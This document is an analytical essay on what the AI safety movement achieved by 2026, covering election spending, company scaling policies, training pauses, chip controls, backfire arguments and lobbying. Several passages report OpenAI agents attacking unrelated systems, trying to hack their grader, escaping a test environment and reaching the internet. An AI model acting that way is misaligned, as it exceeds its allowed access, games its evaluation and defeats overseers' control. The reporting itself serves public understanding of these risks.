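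Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake succeeded because most voters pay no attention to crypto, so politicians lose nothing by giving way to the industry, whereas AI matters to far more people. The article came out the day before Bores lost, but his defeat doesn't refute this argument. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, similarly said he expects members of Congress to fear angering voters over AI much more than they fear the industry's money.

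Congress's behaviour gives some support to those who doubt that Bores's defeat scared politicians away from AI safety. The FRONTIER Act appeared the next month, and members of both parties founded the House safety caucus in November. But the summer's security incidents also gave Congress reasons to act, so this shows only that any fear was weaker than those reasons. Some members might have joined the caucus but still been afraid to talk about licensing.

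Some of the industry's donors also lost enthusiasm. Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million and told staff that Leading the Future had "become so much of a distraction for people here". Employees had objected strongly after the Bores race. The investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

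Brockman's message is good evidence that the spending had become a problem for OpenAI, though he didn't say it had failed to frighten anyone. He seems to have been moved by pressure from the company's own staff, some of whom share the safety movement's worries. Crypto donors don't appear to have faced similar pressure in 2024. Representative Greg Casar instead credited progressives, who he said had worked to make the group's money toxic. The two explanations are compatible.

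The retreat from contested races in the autumn is more ambiguous. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was, but that doesn't explain why Public First, which had voters on its side, also pulled back from most general elections. A simpler explanation is that primaries are cheaper to influence, which is roughly the reason Leading the Future gave. Leading the Future also kept money in reserve. It held $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and finished with just over $20 million and plans to spend in 2028. An unspent reserve can still worry politicians thinking about the next election.

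Not everyone thinks the strategy has failed. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter rules on political money, told Scripps News in September that the spending was "absolutely working" and would bring results in the new Congress. The group's 2026 report, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, argues that large election spending shapes what winners support once in office. This is plausible, and Leading the Future needs fewer allies in office than Public First does, because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. But Ghosh was making a prediction about members who haven't yet cast a vote.

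Campaign money can also reassure legislators who want to regulate AI. Anyone who sponsors an AI bill in 2027 will know that pro-regulation donors provided about $19 million for the last sponsor the industry attacked. Legislators may also fear spending by pro-regulation groups. Guardrails Alliance, which formed in June to counter Leading the Future, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat, and he lost to a challenger it supported. The Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, although one race doesn't show that the money decided it. Sherrod Brown, the best-known candidate to lose after Fairshake spent against him, won a Senate seat in Ohio in November after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centres.

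Fear of the AI industry's campaign money probably restrained Congress less in 2026 than fear of the crypto industry's had after 2024, though how much it restrained anyone is still unknown.

### Money from an AI company

Much of the pro-regulation money also came from the industry. Scripps News reported in September that half of the donations to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, had come from Anthropic. The company said it made its first gift because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents' money shaped policy (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the super PAC network $1 million of his own money.

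Anthropic's condition that none of its money go to influencing elections addresses only part of the objection, because paying for an organisation's policy campaigns can free other donors' money for candidates. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check how much money was freed this way. Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google have also donated.

The electoral effort might have been far smaller if one company had chosen differently, so it is weak evidence of broad support for the movement. Voters and politicians also may not distinguish between the two sets of AI donors. Leading the Future used Bores's outside support against him in its ads, and Lasher dismissed both camps in one sentence. Casar has urged Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires. If Democrats apply that rule to everyone who got rich from AI, both Public First and Leading the Future could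 lose many Democratic allies.

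## Changes in what companies and governments do

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic put off training its next one by at least six weeks. No American law required either company to do this. The delays were far shorter than anything the AI safety movement has asked for, but they changed what companies did, which a sympathetic speech or a seat in Congress may never do. It is much harder to say whether advocates caused the delays or whether the delays made anyone safer.

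Nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. If a campaign halves the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 90 percent to 95 percent. Someone who initially gave the campaign a 50 percent chance of having worked should raise that estimate to only about 51 percent after ten years without a catastrophe.

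People therefore have to rely on indirect measures. Counts of security incidents are concrete, but they rise when companies disclose more as well as when models become more dangerous. What companies and governments do is a better guide. In *AI governance did not happen*, the blogger asmaderja proposes asking whether anything constrained, delayed or altered AI systems or made them costly to deploy, and whether the constraint outlasted the controversy. By that standard, most official AI governance in 2025 failed, including the summits, while bereaved families who sued, workers who refused to take part and communities that blocked data centres imposed real limits. The standard is demanding but incomplete, because a company can stop training for two weeks without learning anything from the pause.

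### Promises to pause

In 2024 many people in the field expected companies to restrain themselves before any law restrained them. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an April essay series by someone who helped write an early proposal for such restraint, describes the plan. Companies would promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to stop building stronger ones if the safeguards weren't ready. The test results would also help persuade governments to act. Researchers would use the extra time, and the AI systems they already had, to work on the remaining safety problems. A halt seemed politically possible only if clear evidence of danger triggered it.

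The writer thinks the promises have since weakened badly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, many companies' policies never mentioned withdrawing a model, and xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026. Anthropic, which pioneered these policies, then relaxed its own. It also came to employ most of the field's talent, so little of the safety community remained independent of the company.

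Anthropic's documents support the writer's account of its policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

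The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to follow the stricter recommendations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also still promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to publish reports on the risks of its models.

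Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a threshold. For example, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company probably couldn't put in place some of the safeguards needed at higher levels.

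The ambiguous tests also damaged the political half of the plan, since a company that isn't sure its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking a government to step in. Many outsiders saw a broken commitment, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no company's safety promises could be relied on. Anthropic's problem with competitors is real, but its pledge was useful only if the company kept it when doing so became hard. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued.

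The voluntary policies had some lasting effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU later made such documents compulsory. But Anthropic meets those legal duties through a separate compliance framework. If California fines the company for breaking a commitment, the commitment will presumably be one made in that framework, not in the better-known voluntary policy.

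Despite all this, *Have we already lost?* answers no. Almost nobody wants to be killed by an AI system, the American public distrusts the technology, and most of the government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still exist. Anthropic's models had become as good as OpenAI's, which matters to anyone who hopes that a careful company can lead. Existing methods of controlling models had worked for longer than some expected, and nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a lab's work. Faster progress also had a benefit, because people reason better about concrete dangers than abstract ones.

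That July, OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them, which made the confidence in existing methods look premature. The argument about concrete dangers held up much better.

### Steps toward slowing down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

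OpenAI's first pause came three weeks later. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and connects it to a finding that a new model could reach a particular level of hacking ability. If that connection is right, the pause was close to what the 2024 plan envisaged, a halt triggered by a dangerous capability.

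On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

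Federal leaders were less receptive. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

OpenAI paused training again later that month, this time for 11 days, after an AI system in training got onto the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. It resumed with internet access blocked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI wasn't satisfied it would stay within its instructions.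 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Like Britain's voluntary testing agreements, the accord may make a law seem less necessary.

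The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

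Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how quickly companies can use one model to build the next. The law would also let the government block dangerous models. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence.

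In Britain, Burnham that day proposed an international compact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. According to 10 Downing Street, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain would pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

| Step in 2026 | Who has to comply | Who can end it |
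|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | OpenAI, by its own choice | OpenAI, which has ended both |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, by its own choice | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Six companies, but no court can enforce it | Any company that signed, for itself |
| US-China incident hotline | The two governments, if they choose to use it | Either government |
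| Anthropic's training delay and outside evaluators | Anthropic, by its own choice | Anthropic |
| Amodei's and OpenAI's November proposals | Nobody, unless Congress or the companies adopt them | Not applicable |
| British compact | Nobody yet | Not applicable |

None of these steps imposes an enforceable duty on a frontier developer. However, the federal government had already shown that it could stop a release without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. For those weeks, the government exercised something like the blocking power the movement wants, but under rules meant to control exports.

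### How far a company will go alone

Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's own practice falls short of the law Amodei proposes. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests why a company can sincerely want a rule that it won't follow alone. Suppose two labs each score 3 points if both wait and 1 if both race, while a lab that races against one that waits scores 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other lab does, so both race and score 1, although both would prefer 3. If a regulator takes 2 points from any lab that races, waiting scores higher whatever the other lab does.

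Real companies have more room to slow down than this. OpenAI lost nearly four weeks of frontier training to its two pauses and remained a leading developer. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of use, and that such requirements slow the company's releases. These changes are meaningful, but OpenAI decides what counts as passing.

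Outsiders also can't easily check how well the companies keep their newer promises. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but finds that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He expects that a developer that treats risk reports as a formality could satisfy the requirement without changing much.

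Companies' written promises have been a poor guide to what they do. In February Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, but in November it delayed training anyway. OpenAI, whose policy had been looser than Anthropic's, stopped training twice. Advocates spent years getting companies to write down the conditions for a pause. It is unclear how much this mattered, though it may have helped OpenAI's staff recognise a dangerous level of hacking ability.

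### What caused the slowdown

Security incidents are the strongest explanation for these changes because they account for the timing. Campaigners had been asking companies to slow down since 2023, and OpenAI did so within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, then again after the breach in September. Amodei names the July attack as one of two things that changed his mind. He fears that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

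His other reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it can increasingly help to build its own successors. This is hard to separate from the incidents, because more capable agents can do more damage when they escape. The faster progress may explain Anthropic's training delay better than the incidents do. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports the company as saying that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

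Employees probably also influenced their companies, but mostly after events had proved them right. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. By late September, researchers' concerns were enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, according to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new models entirely. Some of this pressure reflects the movement's influence, since many people from the safety field now work at these companies.

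Sacks offers a less flattering explanation of Amodei's November plan, which he calls "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large lab can absorb but a small company adapting models for business customers can't. His economic argument is plausible, and Anthropic had obvious commercial interests at the time. It had listed its shares on the Nasdaq less than two weeks before Amodei published the plan, and they rose about 8 percent on the day of publication.

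Other details don't fit the charge well. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he says obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from liability. Anthropic's scaling policy also says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. In September, Trump had suggested that strongly implemented regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that it would protect them.

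Commercial interest better explains the limits of the companies' restraint. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it can't cancel. A company with those bills can withstand a six-week delay much more easily than an open-ended pause.

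Amodei gives outside campaigners little credit. He says the idea of pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He has reasons to distance himself from people who protest outside his offices, so his account isn't decisive. His plan also gives the more ambitious groups little of what they want. Safety experts told Common Dreams that it wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

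Advocates and safety researchers had more influence on what slowing down involved. Amodei's example of an outside evaluator is METR, a research group that tests the abilities of AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. Without such groups, a frightened company could still have stopped training, but it would have had few independent experts to call on. Most likely, the incidents and faster progress determined when companies slowed down, and years of work by the safety field gave them some idea of what to do next.

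### Chip controls

Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are hard to count as a success for the movement, because many advocates, including Public First and Anthropic, wanted them, but the government adopted them for other reasons. For most of the past year, policy moved toward loosening the limits. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By the following May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

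Policy turned towards stricter chip controls in the autumn. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive at a major Nvidia customer, who was close to Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe a push in both parties to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill, with support from Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

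Unlike the companies' promises, the November rule is legally binding. Officials had probably been working on it before the scandal broke, since 18 days is very little time to write a technical regulation. But the public argument was about espionage and China's military, and hardly at all about losing control of AI. Policy moved closer to what the movement wanted, but the movement may have contributed almost nothing to the change.

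It is also unclear how much the rule lowers the risk the movement worries about. Amodei argues that the controls would let the United States regulate its own companies without losing its lead to China. But if American developers race one another just as hard instead of using that lead to be more careful, the controls will slow Chinese companies without reducing the danger from American ones. Tighter controls might also make China less willing to join the kind of treaty PauseAI wants, although Amodei thinks the United States can pursue both.

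Someone who cares only about the outcome should welcome a useful rule whatever the motive behind it. An advocate who had a chip bill ready before the scandal may deserve some credit for what Congress does afterward. But a donor has no reason to pay for a rule that would have passed anyway.

When governments and companies act for their own reasons, those reasons also affect what a measure contains and how long it lasts. The administration put security concerns aside in 2025 when Huang lobbied for sales to China, and it could do so again once the scandal fades. OpenAI paused in September because a model had reached the internet, so it resumed once it had cut off the connection. The halt PauseAI proposed would have lasted until someone could guarantee that the next model was safe.

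## The argument that safety advocacy made AI riskier

A campaign fails if it has no effect, and it backfires if it leaves the world less safe than it would have been otherwise. A bill that doesn't become law is decent evidence of failure, but to show a backfire, a critic has to describe what would have happened without the movement and explain why that would have been less dangerous.

Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay first published in Palladium Magazine. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had made a similar charge seven months earlier. Landau-Taylor argues that advocates warned for two decades that superintelligence was achievable and would be immensely powerful, and that some ambitious people took this as a reason to build it themselves. According to the essay,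 these people founded the leading AI companies, often with the movement's money and recruits, and the companies did far more to speed up AI than to make anyone careful.

Most of this happened before 2023, so the charge is mainly against the movement's early thinkers and donors. But Landau-Taylor thinks the movement's lobbyists are repeating the mistake. If they convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, he expects the government to fund AI for military purposes rather than use regulation to stop its development.

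### How the three companies began

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had already decided to build DeepMind when they went to America to look for money. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to start the safety movement, and he introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's research institute, invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, Business Insider reported.

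The introduction and the money are well documented, but the claim that DeepMind needed them is only an inference. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to win Thiel over by talking about chess, so he might well have found another way to reach Thiel or somebody else. Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, a critical early investor, but Tallinn's fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. By late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to fund further, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, although Facebook had offered more. With companies that large bidding, DeepMind could probably have found money without the movement.

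The case against the movement is stronger for OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded "almost definitely not", and so thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The messages, both in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show the reaction Landau-Taylor describes, in which people who worry about AI decide to build it.

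It is less clear that the movement caused the worry. Landau-Taylor points to a 2015 Future of Life Institute conference, where Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety months before they helped found OpenAI. The timing suggests a link, but the founders' emails from that year are mostly about Google, DeepMind, hiring and pay, and mention neither the conference nor Yudkowsky. Musk also had a grievance, because he had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost to Google. Hassabis believed that Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, used what they heard at a meeting of DeepMind's safety board to start a rival, which would mean that a meeting intended to make AI safer helped start the race.

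The largest documented gift came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it cared less about the money than about the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was perhaps a fifth of its donations. The grant came too late to explain OpenAI's founding, and without it OpenAI might have turned to commercial investors sooner.

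Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of people worried about AI. The value of that endorsement is hard to measure, but a sense of mission did help OpenAI recruit. It paid its founding team $275,000 a year plus stock, although Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. The offer also suggests that these researchers would have built AI anyway, for a different employer.

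Anthropic has the closest ties to the movement. Astral Codex Ten describes its founders as OpenAI safety researchers who wanted a company even more concerned with safety. Tallinn led its first funding round. According to Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which Tallinn also joined. Bankman-Fried was then one of the biggest donors to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The AI safety movement also contributed less directly. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists research training and career advice that steered people towards the labs.

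Money and people from the AI safety movement helped create Anthropic, a frontier developer, but this doesn't show how much faster AI progressed as a result. Its founders had already worked on GPT-3, an early large language model, and would probably have kept building such models somewhere.

One episode suggests that a cautious company can speed up its rivals. According to *Book review*, AI companies were wary of releasing new models until late 2022, when OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but held it back.

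### Whether warnings made governments race

David Sacks and other American officials talk about AI as a race. But Sacks and President Trump have been among the people most dismissive of the movement's warnings, so they evidently had other reasons to want to win. Governments were also interested in AI before the movement lobbied much. Lawfare describes G7 statements of the late 2010s as mostly about AI's benefits, with some attention to risks.

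Officials could still have accepted the claim that AI will be immensely powerful while ignoring the claim that it is dangerous. Some advocates, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, encourage this by promising to keep America ahead. But nobody has shown that such messages increased government spending, and private companies still build the leading models. Landau-Taylor's prediction of a military takeover of AI research has not come true so far, but he gave no date for it.

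### What might have happened anyway

An obvious reply is that AI was going to make money, so investors would have paid for it whatever Yudkowsky wrote. Facebook's and Google's bids for DeepMind support this. So do scaling laws, the pattern in which models kept improving as companies trained them with more data and computing power.

But some of the people who established that pattern were worried about safety. Anthropic (2021) lists scaling laws, along with GPT-3, among its team's earlier research. DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while, according to *Book review*. If a well-funded rival could miss the importance of scale, OpenAI probably did make large language models arrive sooner, though anything from months to several years seems possible. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but the LessWrong reviewer, working from the same history,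 isn't convinced.

Another reply accepts that the movement sped up AI but holds that less careful people would otherwise have built it. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world without DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone warning about superintelligence. Progress starts more slowly, cloud companies sell language models as dull office infrastructure, and nobody pays much attention to safety. When the companies discover that scaling up models works, they advance very quickly because they already have better hardware. If the price of computing halves every two years, a company that starts four years late can buy four times as much for the same money.

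The story is fiction and says that it isn't evidence, but it usefully illustrates how a delay can lead to a faster and more careless finish. In reality, the safety frameworks that are now compulsory began with Anthropic's, and it is hard to see who would have written the first one if nobody at the labs had been worried.

Defenders of the movement can't fully rely on both replies. If the same investment would have produced much the same companies even without the movement, it deserves little blame for the speed of AI development but also little credit for the companies' caution. If the founders' beliefs made a real difference, the movement bears some responsibility for both. The most favourable consistent position is that beliefs determined how the builders of powerful AI behaved but had little effect on when it arrived, which depended mostly on money.

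Some defenders add that misusing a warning doesn't make it false. That is correct, since AI is no less dangerous because Altman used the danger as a reason to build it, but it is a weaker defence of the decision to spread the warning so widely. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, about this in 2013. Both agreed that raising awareness might well speed up the research they feared, and neither explained why the benefits would be greater. This is his recollection, but he has long been part of that community's wider circle, and the risk was clearly foreseeable.

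His argument is weakened by his own view that slowing AI down wouldn't help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle a later breakthrough less competently, so if he thought superintelligence were coming soon, he would want it even sooner. On that view, any speed the movement added did no harm. He has shown at most that the movement worked against its own goals, which matters only to people who value the lost time.

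There is some reason to value slower AI progress. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader replied that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower progress leaves more time to learn from them. OpenAI responded to such a warning when it paused training for the first time, soon after the Hugging Face attack.

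### Provoking the opposition

Another charge is that the movement's early wins created its opponents. The timing is consistent with this, since the super PAC Leading the Future began its election spending after legislatures in California and New York had passed frontier AI bills. But opponents usually organise against a movement that is making progress. Governors signed all three of the state frontier laws after the super PAC launched, so its creation didn't leave the movement worse off than when the movement began.

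The charge could still prove right if Congress overrides state law. Losing only the laws advocates had won would return them roughly to where they began. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would leave them worse off if it also removed child-safety or consumer laws that states would have passed without the safety movement's help. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 might have done that, and it is the closest the movement has come to a political backfire.

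### Violence

Critics also worry that some people will turn to violence if they hear often enough that a few executives are about to kill everyone. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

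Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home, setting a gate on fire. Within an hour a man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes. They say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction".

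He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and who they thought might have helped him.

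Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's online forum. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes him writing there the previous December that it was "time to actually act", and says a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. But Fox 11's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* dates his activity on the forum to two years before the attack. PauseAI, which has since removed him, and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the violence.

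The movement's arguments clearly influenced what he wrote. It is much less certain that they caused the attack, given his lawyer's account of his mental state and the fact that Altman connected the attack to a critical profile of himself. Two incidents are also too few to show that talk of extinction makes violence more common.

The political damage seems to have been small so far. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law less than three months after the attack on Altman's home, and members of both parties founded the House safety caucus that November. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that confrontational protest can help moderate groups by drawing attention to an issue, but that violence can tarnish a whole movement. A deadly attack might have done much more damage.

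### What would settle the sign

The main backfire argument depends on three quantities: how much sooner AI arrived because of the movement, how much each lost year raises the risk, and how much the extra caution lowers it. In the hypothetical cases below, risk means the chance of an eventual catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Years sooner | Risk added per lost year | Risk removed by caution | Net change in risk |
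|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The movement backfired only in the first case. Halving the lost years reverses the result. If losing years does no harm, as Landau-Taylor's view of delay implies, any useful caution is a gain.

Internal records from Google and Facebook could narrow down the number of years by showing how close either company was to training large language models on its own. Researchers estimating the benefit of caution would need to know whether the labs' safeguards work on models capable of causing a catastrophe, and whether companies without safety-minded founders would have adopted them anyway. The harm from losing a year is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what researchers and governments would have done with the time.

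New warnings about AI are unlikely to speed up its development as much as the early ones may have, because companies and governments already know that AI may be immensely powerful. A donor deciding whether to fund advocacy today therefore needs to estimate its effects separately from those of past advocacy.

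## Industry money, institutions and party politics as explanations

Three years of lobbying have produced no federal law on frontier models. Many explanations for this involve causes outside the AI safety movement. Companies have more money, Congress's rules make bills easy to block, and the 2024 election brought in a hostile administration. All three are true, but none explains the whole record.

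### What each side spends on lobbying

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The company figures below come from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). The total for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) comes from Legis1, a company that sells political data. The last figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, which marks it as unverifiable.

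| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | April to June 2026 | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | April to June 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | April to June 2026 | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | April to June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| ARI | April 2024 to early 2026 | $2.81 million |
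| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | About $420,000 |

Meta therefore spent about twice as much in three months as ARI did in roughly two years. Spending rose again in the third quarter, to $2.11 million at Anthropic and $1.53 million at OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

Industry's advantage in lobbyists is just as large. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hirings.

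Both sets of figures are loose measures of opposition to the movement. Meta also lobbies on matters unrelated to AI, and Public Citizen counted every lobbyist who reported working on AI even once that year, including those for Netflix and the American Hospital Association. Advocates also spend money that lobbying reports don't cover. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported that Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to win conservative support for AI safeguards. That is more than five times ARI's total lobbying spending.

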